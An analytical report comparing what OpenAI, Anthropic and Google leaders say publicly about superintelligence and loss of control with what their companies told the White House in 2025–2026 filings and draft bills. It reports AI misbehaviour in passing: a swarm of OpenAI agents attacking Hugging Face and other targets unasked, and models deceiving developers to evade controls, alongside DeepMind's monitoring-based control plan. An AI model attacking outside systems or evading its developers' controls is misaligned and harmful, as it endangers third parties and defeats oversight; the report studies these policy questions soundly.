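A month after the hearing, Altman discussed superintelligence at much greater length in "The Gentle Singularity", published on 10 June. He wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that OpenAI was, above all, "a superintelligence research company". He also wrote that people could now use AI to speed up AI research, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help.

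Altman suggested first solving the alignment problem, which he defined as being able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. He said the world should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and avoid concentrating it in any one person, company or country. He warned that even a small misalignment could do a great deal of damage when hundreds of millions of people used the same system.

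The essay was still hopeful. Altman's example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their own long-term interests, and he did not suggest that a misaligned system might kill anyone. But by making alignment the first step, he implied that it would be a mistake to spread superintelligence before solving alignment. OpenAI's next filing to the White House included no comparable step.

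### The October filing and the November post

OpenAI wrote to the Office of Science and Technology Policy again on 27 October 2025, apparently in response to the office's September call for examples of federal rules that hinder AI. Lehane (2025), by then the company's chief global affairs officer, asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new power capacity a year. China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51, a difference he called an "electron gap". He mentioned AGI in the letter only when stating OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

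The September call was worded narrowly, which makes it less surprising that OpenAI's filing left out superintelligence. But OpenAI went beyond the question and also asked for tax credits for manufacturers, money to train workers, and a strategic reserve of copper and other raw materials. The last of the filing's four parts was about making sure that frontier AI systems advance national security, so the filing did cover the most capable systems.

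In that part, OpenAI made several practical requests about safety:

- It asked for general permission to test models for dangerous knowledge of CBRN weapons with vetted staff. Under export rules, a company may otherwise need a licence before it shares such material with foreign nationals, even inside the United States.
- It wanted legal immunity for responsible companies that check, under strict conditions, whether their models can produce material that sexually exploits children.
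- It asked the government to give more staff and technical resources to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the Trump administration had renamed the AI Safety Institute. CAISI would evaluate models, compare foreign systems with American ones and publish an annual report on its work.

These are sensible ways to make testing easier, and they suggest that OpenAI gave safety some attention. But as in 2023, OpenAI did not include the warning that would explain why they matter, which is that a system might itself act against its developers' wishes. It referred instead to "the risks posed by frontier AI systems" and to malicious use by hostile states.

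OpenAI also renewed its request for preemption, with slightly broader wording. In March, it had wanted to exempt participating companies from state rules on frontier model "security". In October, it proposed that Congress exempt companies that worked with CAISI from state laws on frontier model "security and safety". Under this proposal, states could still pass laws on subjects such as child safety and AI education. It also said that federal regulation should not get ahead of standards agreed on by industry and experts, and that any new federal rules should have regular reviews and expiry dates.

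Ten days later, OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which Altman shared on X, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Issues Warning on AI’s Acceleration From Inside the Fast Lane*. OpenAI wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and that "obviously, no one should deploy superintelligent systems" that people cannot reliably align and control. It also asked whether the whole field should slow down to study these systems more carefully as recursive self-improvement came closer.

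The October filing contains none of these three points. Comparing these two documents is a better test than comparing the filing with one of Altman's essays, because OpenAI issued both documents in its own name and both concern what governments should do about AI. Ten days is also too short for an ordinary change of mind to be a likely explanation. Compared as a matched pair, the documents show a much more serious omission than the sentence about AGI safety that OpenAI dropped in March.

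The two documents also describe AI differently. In the post, OpenAI distinguished between two views and took both seriously. In one, AI is a "normal technology" that spreads like the printing press, and in the other, superintelligence arrives at a speed that humanity has never experienced. OpenAI wrote the filing almost entirely from the first view, and at the end called AI "an innovation like electricity".

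OpenAI's policy requests were much more consistent. In the post, the company said that AI at about current levels needed "minimal additional regulatory burdens" and should not face a "50-state patchwork". Both positions were in line with its filing to the White House. OpenAI asked for similar rules in both places, but told only the public about the possible catastrophe.

### OpenAI's account of its position

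OpenAI's explanation in the same post makes its requests fairly coherent. It said ordinary policy should work for ordinary AI, so most developers need few extra rules now. If superintelligence arrives quickly, it said, ordinary regulation probably won't achieve much, and companies will instead have to work closely with the executive branches of several countries, for example to prevent bioterrorism and deal with AI that improves itself.

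Altman had also written in "Reflections" that the best way to make an AI system safe was to release it gradually, so that society could adapt and developers could learn from experience. Someone who believes this may see a filing about adoption, electricity and government contracts as partly a safety document, even if it rarely mentions danger.

These arguments explain OpenAI's policy requests better than its silence about superintelligence. If companies must work closely with the executive branch on self-improving AI, a filing addressed to the White House seems a natural place to mention it. OpenAI also had not told officials that such AI was far off. It said in March that the industry was approaching AGI, and in May Altman expected to reach it before President Trump left office. By OpenAI's own forecast, the harder questions would therefore begin while the administration's plans were in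 effect.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that AGI and superintelligence are different things, and that a company could expect the first within four years while thinking the second too uncertain for a list of immediate requests. It could also argue that CAISI, with more staff and better access to models, was the institution most likely to notice dangerous self-improvement, whether or not the filing mentioned that risk. But the filing could have connected CAISI's testing to self-improvement in a single sentence, and officials would then have known why the testing mattered so much.

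### Mandatory rules in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety, as Reuters reported, and Altman joined the calls to slow development. Eighteen months earlier, the company had asked the White House for a "purely voluntary" partnership. The new request does not by itself show that Altman's beliefs had changed.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, like many AI companies, was pursuing recursive self-improvement. Some people hoped that it would help researchers solve alignment, while many safety experts feared that AI's other abilities would advance faster than alignment did. OpenAI's November 2025 post had suggested that the field might need to consider slowing down as it neared recursive self-improvement, so support for a slower pace in 2026 is consistent with the company's earlier public position. That support is harder to reconcile with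 the 2025 filings, which gave the White House no hint that OpenAI might ever want a slower pace.

OpenAI also made proposals about the economics of advanced AI in a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Forrest and Caravello, in *Superintelligence Status Report*, a podcast episode from the law firm Paul, Weiss, describe it as suggesting proactive measures to help society through the economic and social changes that AI may bring. Like the call for mandatory rules, the paper was addressed to the general public rather than written in answer to a government's questions. Because a company chooses the subject of such a paper, it is weak evidence of what the company would volunteer in a consultation.

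The voluntary safety pact of late September 2026 is a government text from the same weeks, but it is a poor substitute for a filing. It contains only what the parties could agree to sign, which fell well short of the mandatory rules OpenAI had requested earlier that month. It does not show whether OpenAI, when it asked officials for binding rules, told them it feared losing control of its own systems or spoke mainly of cyberattacks and China, as it had in March 2025.

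## How do Dario Amodei's risk estimates compare with Anthropic's filings?

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that AI systems as capable as Nobel laureates could arrive by late 2026 or 2027. It warned that foreign adversaries and other bad actors might steal or misuse these systems, but did not warn that the systems might escape human control. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave that warning publicly four days later. Anthropic named loss of control in a 2026 policy paper, but by that autumn its critics were instead complaining that its proposed law was too weak for the danger the company described.

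### What Amodei's numbers refer to

Amodei's best-known estimate dates from September 2025, when he told the Axios AI + DC Summit that there was a 25 percent chance of AI going "really, really badly". According to Mint, an Indian newspaper, he had in mind outcomes that could destabilise society, create existential threats or involve severe misuse of AI. That list is Mint's paraphrase, and it doesn't show how much of the 25 percent Amodei would assign to each item. The figure might include a cyberattack that wrecked a country's banks, which nearly everyone would survive. It is therefore not his probability of human extinction, which is presumably lower.

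Amodei gave the remaining 75 percent to very good outcomes, which leaves nothing for middling ones, so he was probably expressing a rough attitude rather than reporting a calculation. He also stressed that human choices and governance could affect the outcome. If he is right, governments have a good reason to want to hear about the danger.

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that within two to four years AI models would match Nobel laureates in many fields and do any work that people can do remotely. This higher figure is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, though it is easy to mistake for an estimate of danger. He was speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He allowed that progress might stop within months, in which case people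 would laugh at him for the next ten years.

In September, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents (programs that act with little supervision) could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This forecast describes what such a swarm could do and doesn't give the probability that it will happen.

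### The filing of March 2025

Anthropic (2025) submitted a ten-page response to the AI Action Plan RFI on 6 March 2025, under a limit of 15 pages. It began by defining "powerful AI" as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in every way a person can, work alone on complex tasks for days or weeks, and operate laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. It compared such AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

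Anthropic wrote in its filing that these systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but in its public announcement of the filing it said it expected them in late 2026 or early 2027. *What AI companies want from Trump*, a round-up of the filings in the newsletter Transformer, uses the announcement's firmer wording. The difference is small, and elsewhere in the filing Anthropic stated flatly that powerful AI would arrive during the Trump administration. Officials who read the filing learned roughly what Anthropic expected AI to do and when, whereas OpenAI's filing a week later named AGI without defining it.

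Half of Anthropic's requests were about national security:

- **Testing.** The government should keep the AI Safety Institute, and build the expertise and classified computing facilities to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for "national security uses and misuses".
- **Export controls.** The United States should restrict sales to China of the H20, an advanced chip that the existing rules did not cover. Countries with a high risk of smuggling should have to sign agreements with Washington before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.
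- **Laboratory security.** AI companies should get classified channels to the intelligence agencies, faster security clearances and new federal standards for protecting the places where they train and run models.

The other half was about prosperity. Besides asking for more electricity, Anthropic wanted the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to give them AI tools for those tasks. It also asked for better statistics on how AI affects work.

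Anthropic's 2025 filing reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic had also found that DeepSeek's R1 model answered most questions about turning biology into weapons, even when the questioner's malice was obvious. It wrote that if evidence showed AI posed critical risks to national security, the law should require developers like itself to test for them. That month, OpenAI was asking for a purely voluntary arrangement. Transformer still found nothing "particularly stringent" in Anthropic's requests, which is fair given what the company told NTIA in 2023. Anthropic wanted then to halt the deployment of models that were too risky, a request missing from the 2025 filing.

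The filing never mentions extinction, misalignment or loss of control. Under a heading about taking the "opportunities and risks of powerful AI seriously", it discusses only economic and national security implications. Anthropic came closest in the last of its eight recommendations on laboratory security, which proposed studying measures that might become appropriate to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models". A specialist might recognise a worry about AI escaping its developers, but other readers would more likely think of theft, because the rest of the list is about foreign spies and protecting secrets.

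### Amodei's talk four days later

Amodei's appearance at the Council on Foreign Relations is unusually well suited to comparison with this filing. He spoke there the following Monday, covered the same subjects and took a question about the filing.

| Subject | Anthropic's filing, 6 March | Amodei's talk, 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of powerful AI | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | Two, three or maybe four years away |
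| Biological and similar weapons | A current model shows "concerning improvements" | Without safeguards, the number of people able to do highly destructive things could rise from tens of thousands to tens of millions |
| Theft by China | Better security and intelligence sharing | Spies may already be stealing secrets worth $100 million that fit in a few lines of code |
| Work | Better statistics, and a look at the effect on the tax base | AI will be better than almost all people at almost everything |
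| AI pursuing its own aims | One proposed study of "control" over agentic models | It "could be a threat to kind of all of humanity" |

Amodei was blunter than the filing on every subject except the date, which is normal for a live conversation. The two differ in substance only on the warning in the last row. Amodei said that if you have a country of geniuses in a data centre, the natural question is "what is their intent?" He didn't think it was safe to assume that AI systems would do what their designers or users wanted, because developers grow these systems more than they build them. Anthropic used the same image in its filing to the White House but didn't raise the question of intent. It wrote instead that powerful AI would ask for clarification and feedback when needed, "much like a highly capable employee would".

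Amodei also provided the best defence of the omission. He called the danger "speculative" for now, and said that stronger evidence might make it easier to work with China on it. A company asked for its highest priorities could reasonably leave out a speculative risk. But Anthropic had five pages to spare, and it did suggest that the White House and Congress examine how AI might reshape the national tax base, which was almost as speculative in March 2025.

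Amodei had just spoken of a threat to all of humanity. Asked next about the filing, he described its risk side entirely in terms of national security: export controls, testing and industrial espionage. He said the AI Safety Institute was "probably misnamed", because its real work was to measure national security risks, and that Anthropic had no opinion on what the government called it. He used the same language as the filing when he spoke about policy, so that language can't be attributed simply to staff who did not share his fears.

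He seems to have known the filing only in outline, though. He listed faster drug approval as one of its main elements, but the filing does not discuss it, and he left out the long proposal on the government's use of AI.

Later the investor Esther Dyson suggested from the audience that people using AI were a bigger risk than AI itself. Amodei replied that nobody should treat one risk as a distraction from another, and that people misusing AI systems and the systems being hard to control were both big risks. Anthropic had told the White House about only one of these risks.

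Anthropic's filing keeps Amodei's forecast of AI capability. It presents the danger mainly as a matter of national security, which partly reflects his own concerns. He had been warning about biological attacks since at least 2023, so the filing's passage on biological weapons is a fair, if restrained, statement of something he fears. The filing comes close to omitting loss of control, apart from one recommendation that treats control as a branch of security.

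### The essays before and after the filing

The only essay by Amodei that Anthropic cited in the filing was *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), the source of the phrase "country of geniuses". It describes what AI could achieve if things go well, such as a decade's progress in biology in a single year. Unlike Anthropic's 2023 comment to NTIA, the filing doesn't link to the franker *Core Views on AI Safety*, so an official who followed the references to learn what Amodei thought would have read mainly about his hopes for AI.

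In January 2026, Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay on the dangers of AI. He wrote that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summed up his message as a warning of damage to civilisation unless people intervened quickly and wisely. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he first wanted to be sure AI systems would not "go rogue and overpower humanity", and then turned to misuse by people. Amodei had already expressed the same basic worry in March 2025, so the ten months between the filing and the essay do not suggest a change of mind.

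SiliconANGLE quoted Amodei as saying in the essay that the right place to start was transparency legislation, which would make AI companies disclose their safety practices. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei combined a grave warning with a mild first request in an essay written for the public, so the mild requests in Anthropic's filing are not a sign that it was hiding something from officials.

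Amodei explained these mild requests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He recalled that in 2023 and 2024 it was already clear to Anthropic that autonomous AI might, in extreme cases, threaten humanity, but that most policymakers saw AI as something more like a consumer app or cryptocurrency. Anthropic and other safety advocates therefore asked for measures that would keep options open, including export controls, transparency laws and data on jobs. He conceded that these measures were not enough, but said they had felt like "all that was possible".

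The explanation fits the March 2025 filing, which emphasizes export controls and data on jobs. It fits the 2023 filing less well, because Anthropic asked NTIA for mandatory registration of large training runs and a way to stop dangerous deployments. It also explains only what Anthropic requested, not why the 2025 filing left out loss of control, which Anthropic could have mentioned without requiring the White House to do anything.

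Amodei's remarks at the Council on Foreign Relations suggest why Anthropic might have left out such a sentence anyway. He said most people think of AI as chatbots, so "it sounds crazy" when the industry calls it dangerous. Anthropic badly wanted export controls and may not have wanted to sound crazy in the document requesting them. That can only be part of the reason, because Anthropic had already told the White House to expect a data centre full of AI with Nobel-level intellect within about two years, which could also sound crazy. Amodei also said the public's lack of awareness kept him up at night, and a filing was a chance to make officials more aware.

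By September 2026, Amodei thought the evidence justified slowing down AI development. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, without being asked to. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and that democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He also wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. A real change of view therefore explains why Anthropic did not ask for a slower pace in 2025, but not why it left out a warning about risks he already believed in.

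### Loss of control in the June 2026 framework

Anthropic published a policy paper, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), in the same month as Amodei's essay on policy. The paper names loss of control as one of four catastrophic risks that the largest developers should have to test their models for. The other three are biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. Developers would also have to report certain serious incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls.

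Anthropic chose the framework's subject, since it was not responding to a call for comments. But it wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government, under the same president as in March 2025, and this time it named the danger directly.

### The draft bill of October 2026

Anthropic then turned these ideas into a draft bill and showed it privately to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft, and Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, described it as an early draft and one of several competing proposals. The details below come from the framework and two press accounts, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly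 pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | "Significant death, injury, or damage" | To block a model: a foreseeable and imminent danger of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion |
| Source of the harm | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | To block a model: biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model evading its developer's controls |
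| Who can stop a model | Several options, including an agency acting directly or going to court | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request; no other agency may do so |
| Outside evaluators | Possible licensing, and steps to stop companies choosing lenient ones | Registration with Commerce; companies may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with federal rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |

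Fifty deaths is far fewer than extinction would cause, but the figure is a minimum, so using it does not play down the danger. Critics think the threshold is too high. The word "imminent" may matter even more. In September, Amodei feared a swarm that might exist in 6 to 12 months, and a judge could reasonably decide that such a risk was not yet imminent. Automated AI research, one of his two reasons for slowing down, is not among the reported grounds for blocking a model.

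The blogger thezvi collected reactions to Anthropic's draft bill in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had offered. But he thought it weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill from July, and was surprised that Anthropic's draft did not require government licences for auditors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for licensed reviewers.

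Nathan Calvin, another critic, argued that the bill would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a dangerous model. It seemed to take away states' power to suspend one, and it would require the federal government to show that nothing else could prevent an imminent catastrophe. He found this absurd coming from a company that warns AI could kill everyone.

The clause on state law is the easiest to compare with Anthropic's earlier position. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that under the standard Anthropic set in June, a bill weaker than the framework should not override state laws at all. The bill does look weaker on licensing, but it is less clear whether it is weaker on the power to stop a model, because Anthropic had listed going to court as one acceptable option in June.

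Bullock suggested that the bill limits federal power because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse broader powers. Anthropic had grounds for that fear, since CNA reported that the US government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. thezvi thought the company was protecting its business at the expense of safety. Either motive would lead to the same clauses, so the text of the bill doesn't show which was stronger.

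### Anthropic's replies

thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a statement in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics. Cimino said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as Amodei's on pacing were too new to put into legal language. He pointed to additions made since the summer's incidents, including one that would let courts stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

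Cimino's clearest retreat was on state laws. He said Anthropic would rewrite that part to match the framework better and make it plainer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. That may not satisfy Calvin, because requiring a company to be able to shut down its model is different from having the power to order a shutdown. Cimino said only that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the threshold for harm. He defended the role of the courts but accepted that the burden of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

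thezvi replied that officials should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. This is close to Amodei's own reasoning about a threat to humanity. Amodei had written in June, however, that AI did not yet call for rules of that severity, and that policy should address the dangers then emerging.

Anthropic's broader defence is that it has been calling for regulation for several years. A spokesperson said so in September, before the draft leaked, when the Associated Press asked what AI companies stood to gain from their warnings (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*). The record largely supports the claim. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of the White House plan but pressed for strict export controls and transparency standards. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed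 SB 53, California's transparency law, and Amodei says it also backed similar laws in New York and Illinois. But the spokesperson's answer doesn't address whether Anthropic, when it asks for regulation, also tells officials about the worst outcome the regulation is meant to prevent.

Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, had a different objection. He told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose who would grade them, rather than asking for more oversight from the government's own testing body. This is a reasonable worry about the embedded evaluators in Amodei's September plan. It is less fair to the June framework, in which Anthropic wrote that a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluators' work itself.

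## Do Google's filings carry the warnings of Google DeepMind's leaders?

Google's filings mostly do not carry these warnings. The main evidence is Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), its answer to the AI Action Plan RFI, in which the company complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. The only dangers it raised from the most advanced models were threats to national security. Within weeks, researchers at its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a long paper on how to stop AI from seriously harming humanity, which covers existential risk and AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' wishes.

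Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, has since called for safeguards to keep control of AI that improves itself. But his main policy essay of 2026 is milder than the statement he signed in 2023, because it never mentions extinction. Google's own announcements are about as mild as its filing. The warnings therefore seem to differ mainly between Google and Google DeepMind, and less between what Google tells officials and what it tells the public.

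### The filing of March 2025

Google submitted its 12-page filing on 13 March, the same day as OpenAI. It acknowledged that bad actors can misuse AI, like any technology with many uses, and then argued that "misguided regulation" harms innovation and national competitiveness. It welcomed the new administration's change of approach.

Several of Google's requests would have limited what the law could require of developers. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. OpenAI had proposed protecting companies from state laws in return for sharing information with the government. Google asked for this protection without that condition, though it did want a national framework "focused on protecting national security" to replace the state laws.

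Google also urged the government to oppose disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets, help rivals copy a product or show adversaries how to get round a model's protections. It preferred model cards (short documents that describe a model and its testing) and technical reports, which it called "already an industry norm". Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March, 12 days after the filing. PauseAI (2025), a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, complained in an open letter to Hassabis that the release came without a safety report. A minimal model card followed a month later. PauseAI is not neutral, and Google had labelled the model experimental, but a norm that a leading company can ignore for a month is a weak substitute for a legal duty.

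On liability, Google wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". It argued that whoever has the most control over a step should answer for it, and that a model's maker often can't see how customers use the model. By the same principle, a developer would remain responsible for the steps it controls, such as training. Google did not say whether a developer would be responsible for building a model that will help anyone make a weapon on request.

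The filing's most serious treatment of danger comes near the end, under a heading about technical standards. There, Google wrote that rapid advances, "including progress toward Artificial General Intelligence", called for new federal efforts on American leadership and national security. This is its only mention of AGI. It asked the administration to work out which capabilities of the most advanced systems could raise national-security risks, and to develop safeguards with industry. It also suggested four jobs for the Commerce Department and NIST:

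- create voluntary technical evaluations for "major AI risks";
- write guidelines for responsible scaling, which means adding stronger safeguards as models become more capable;
- research safety benchmarks and protections, such as ways to make a model harder to tamper with;
- help to build a private industry of AI evaluators.

Google wanted the government to keep its own ability to test models for CBRN and cyber dangers, and to agree on risk thresholds with allied countries. It proposed that developers test their most sensitive models with their home government, and that other countries accept the results. This would spare Google from repeating the tests in every market, but would also give at least one government a close look at each of these models. An official could learn from these two pages that frontier AI might help someone build a weapon, but not that an AI system might itself become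 the problem, because Google never mentioned misalignment, loss of control or extinction.

Google's filing was three pages under the limit and used most of a page on the review of wrongly granted patents, so lack of space does not explain why it omits the warnings. A footnote mentions Google DeepMind's leaders as winners of the Nobel Prize in chemistry.

### The laboratory's paper on severe harm

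Google DeepMind's technical paper of April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is the closest public counterpart. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how the laboratory intends to build AGI without causing "severe harm", which they define as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They leave the exact threshold for society to decide, but write that a self-driving car crash falls well below it, while existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" are clear examples of severe harm.

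The paper's 30 authors include Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory, who also signed the extinction statement. Hassabis is not an author. A paper by 30 people is weak evidence of what any one of them fears most, but they present it as Google DeepMind's approach, so it shows what the laboratory was willing to publish under its name.

Shah and colleagues grouped the dangers by their cause. In misuse, a person deliberately gets an AI system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, which includes deceiving people and escaping their control. Shah and colleagues concentrated on these two, but they also described harm that AI systems cause by mistake and "structural" harms, which arise when many people and systems interact and no single one is at fault.

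Their plan against misalignment includes a second defence in case the first fails. Developers should first train a model to pursue the goals they intend, using other AI systems to help check work that people can no longer judge unaided. They should then restrict the trained model's access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee who might be a spy. Their paper describes current models as too weak to cause severe harm even if they tried, but warns that this reassurance "may stop applying soon".

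| Subject | Google's filing, March 2025 | Google DeepMind's paper, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | "Progress toward" it, with no date | Powerful AI is plausible by 2030 |
| Gravest harm named | Risks to national security, including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | Permanent destruction of humanity |
| Source of the danger | People who misuse AI | People who misuse AI, and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions |
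| AI that speeds up its own development | Not mentioned | A runaway feedback loop is plausible and would leave little time to react |
| When to act | Regulate uses of AI "only where demonstrably necessary"; identify national-security risks early | Before clear evidence exists, if the harm could be severe |

Google's filing softens the warning about misuse and omits the one about misalignment. Both the filing and Google DeepMind's paper cover weapons and cyberattacks, but only the paper connects them to harm on the scale of humanity.

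Google's request for rules only where they are demonstrably necessary does, however, follow much the same reasoning as Shah and colleagues, who warned that premature regulation often backfires. They gave airline deregulation as a case where fewer rules brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. For most risks, they favoured "observe and mitigate", in which developers release a technology in stages, watch for problems and fix them.

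But Shah and colleagues made an explicit exception for severe harm, because nobody can observe a catastrophe first and fix it afterwards. They drew a comparison with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to rule out by calculation that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In its filing, Google made part of this exception when it asked the government to look for dangerous capabilities before anyone used them. But it limited that search to national security, which left out the category of risk that the laboratory's paper covers at greatest length.

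Shah and colleagues also explained that a careful company can't solve the problem alone, because if another developer doesn't add safeguards, an attacker will use that developer's less secure model. They called governance "equally if not more important" than their technical work but left it outside the scope of the paper. Google's filing was an opportunity to address governance, and in it the company proposed voluntary evaluations. Voluntary standards might be enough if every serious developer adopted them. The paper gives strong reason to doubt that they would, since Shah and colleagues worried about a rival that "races ahead with no regard to safety".

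The comparison is limited because specialists wrote the paper for other specialists and had over 100 pages, whereas Google wrote to officials who had asked for priorities. The paper also leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work and gives no probability of extinction, so it is fairly restrained. Still, its abstract defines severe harm in a single sentence, and Google could have included a similar sentence in its filing.

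### Pichai and the parent company

The filing is close to what Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and its parent Alphabet, had said about AI a month earlier. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he said the biggest risk could be missing out. Google quoted Vice President JD Vance's speech at the same summit in both its filing and its public announcement.

Pichai was blunter in June 2025, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about the chance of AI destroying humanity. He said the underlying risk was pretty high, but that he was optimistic because people would come together to prevent it. That answer is graver than anything in Google's filing, but he gave it in an unscripted interview about three months after the filing, so it doesn't show that he held a different view in March.

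Google's other public writing is no franker about the dangers of AI than the filing. In its announcement of the filing, Google repeated the main requests and referred in passing to "potential risks of frontier AI systems", without naming any. On its public policy site, Google introduces AGI as a tool for discovering drugs, growing the economy and addressing climate change, and promises to put safety "at the heart of its development".

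Google has an "AGI Futures Council" made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, according to its report on responsible AI (Google, 2026). The council gives the people who run the parent company a regular setting in which to discuss AGI. This doesn't show what they believe, but ignorance of the laboratory's concerns is unlikely to be the reason a filing leaves them out.

Google DeepMind does not seem to have answered the RFI separately. If it did not, officials who relied on the filings would have read the parent company's account of the danger but not the laboratory's. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such split between parent company and laboratory, because each filed under the name it uses for its safety research.

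### Hassabis's proposals in 2026

In January 2026, Hassabis told Semafor that slower AI progress "may be a good thing" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He was commenting on shortages of memory chips and other parts, so he was not yet asking anyone to slow down, but he added that little time remained to sort things out before AGI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, he called for worldwide agreement on minimum safety standards, which he said was "vitally needed, because it's going to affect all of humanity" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *WEF 2026*).

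Hassabis made his fullest statement on 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and that progress was "outpacing our understanding of the technology". He said AI already posed problems for cybersecurity and that nuclear and biological threats might soon follow. He saw "on the horizon" a need for safeguards to keep control of AI systems that act independently and improve themselves.

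Hassabis proposed a new US standards body, paid for mostly by the industry and overseen by the federal government. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The scheme would work in stages:

1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that scores high enough counts as a frontier model.
2. Developers voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. It tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or try to get round their safeguards.
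3. Once the tests prove reliable, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Google's 2025 filing proposed voluntary evaluations and safety benchmarks, which resemble the second step. Compulsory tests and a coordinated slowdown go far beyond the filing. Hassabis also raised the problem of controlling AI, which Google had left out, but he gave it only one sentence in an essay that opens and closes with the benefits of AGI.

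The essay came sixteen months after the filing, and events in between gave Hassabis reasons to ask for more. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he called the government's suspension of Anthropic's models in June "a bit of a wake-up call" and described current AI-driven cyber risks as "warning shots". He said that within 18 months, open-source models that no government could control could have such cyber capabilities, along with much graver biological and nuclear ones. He also said that the major companies' own future models would pose risks, which matters because a warning only about open-source models would conveniently apply mostly to Google's competitors.

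The plan would still suit Google in some ways. Critics quoted by Axios feared regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules that keep out rivals, because large AI companies already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complex certification process. Hassabis partly answered this objection by exempting every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, but the exemption wouldn't help a small company or open-source group that reached the frontier. Fortune (2026) said the plan sounded reasonable and called it "certainly politically astute".

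Axios reported that Hassabis had also spent months briefing the Trump administration and European officials before he published. AI executives also spoke directly to heads of government at a G7 meeting in 2026, where they proposed to share some oversight of AI with them through a common system of standards, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). So officials may have heard the warning even if a filing omits it. But private briefings are a poor substitute, since nobody outside the room can check how Hassabis described the danger or hold Google to it later.

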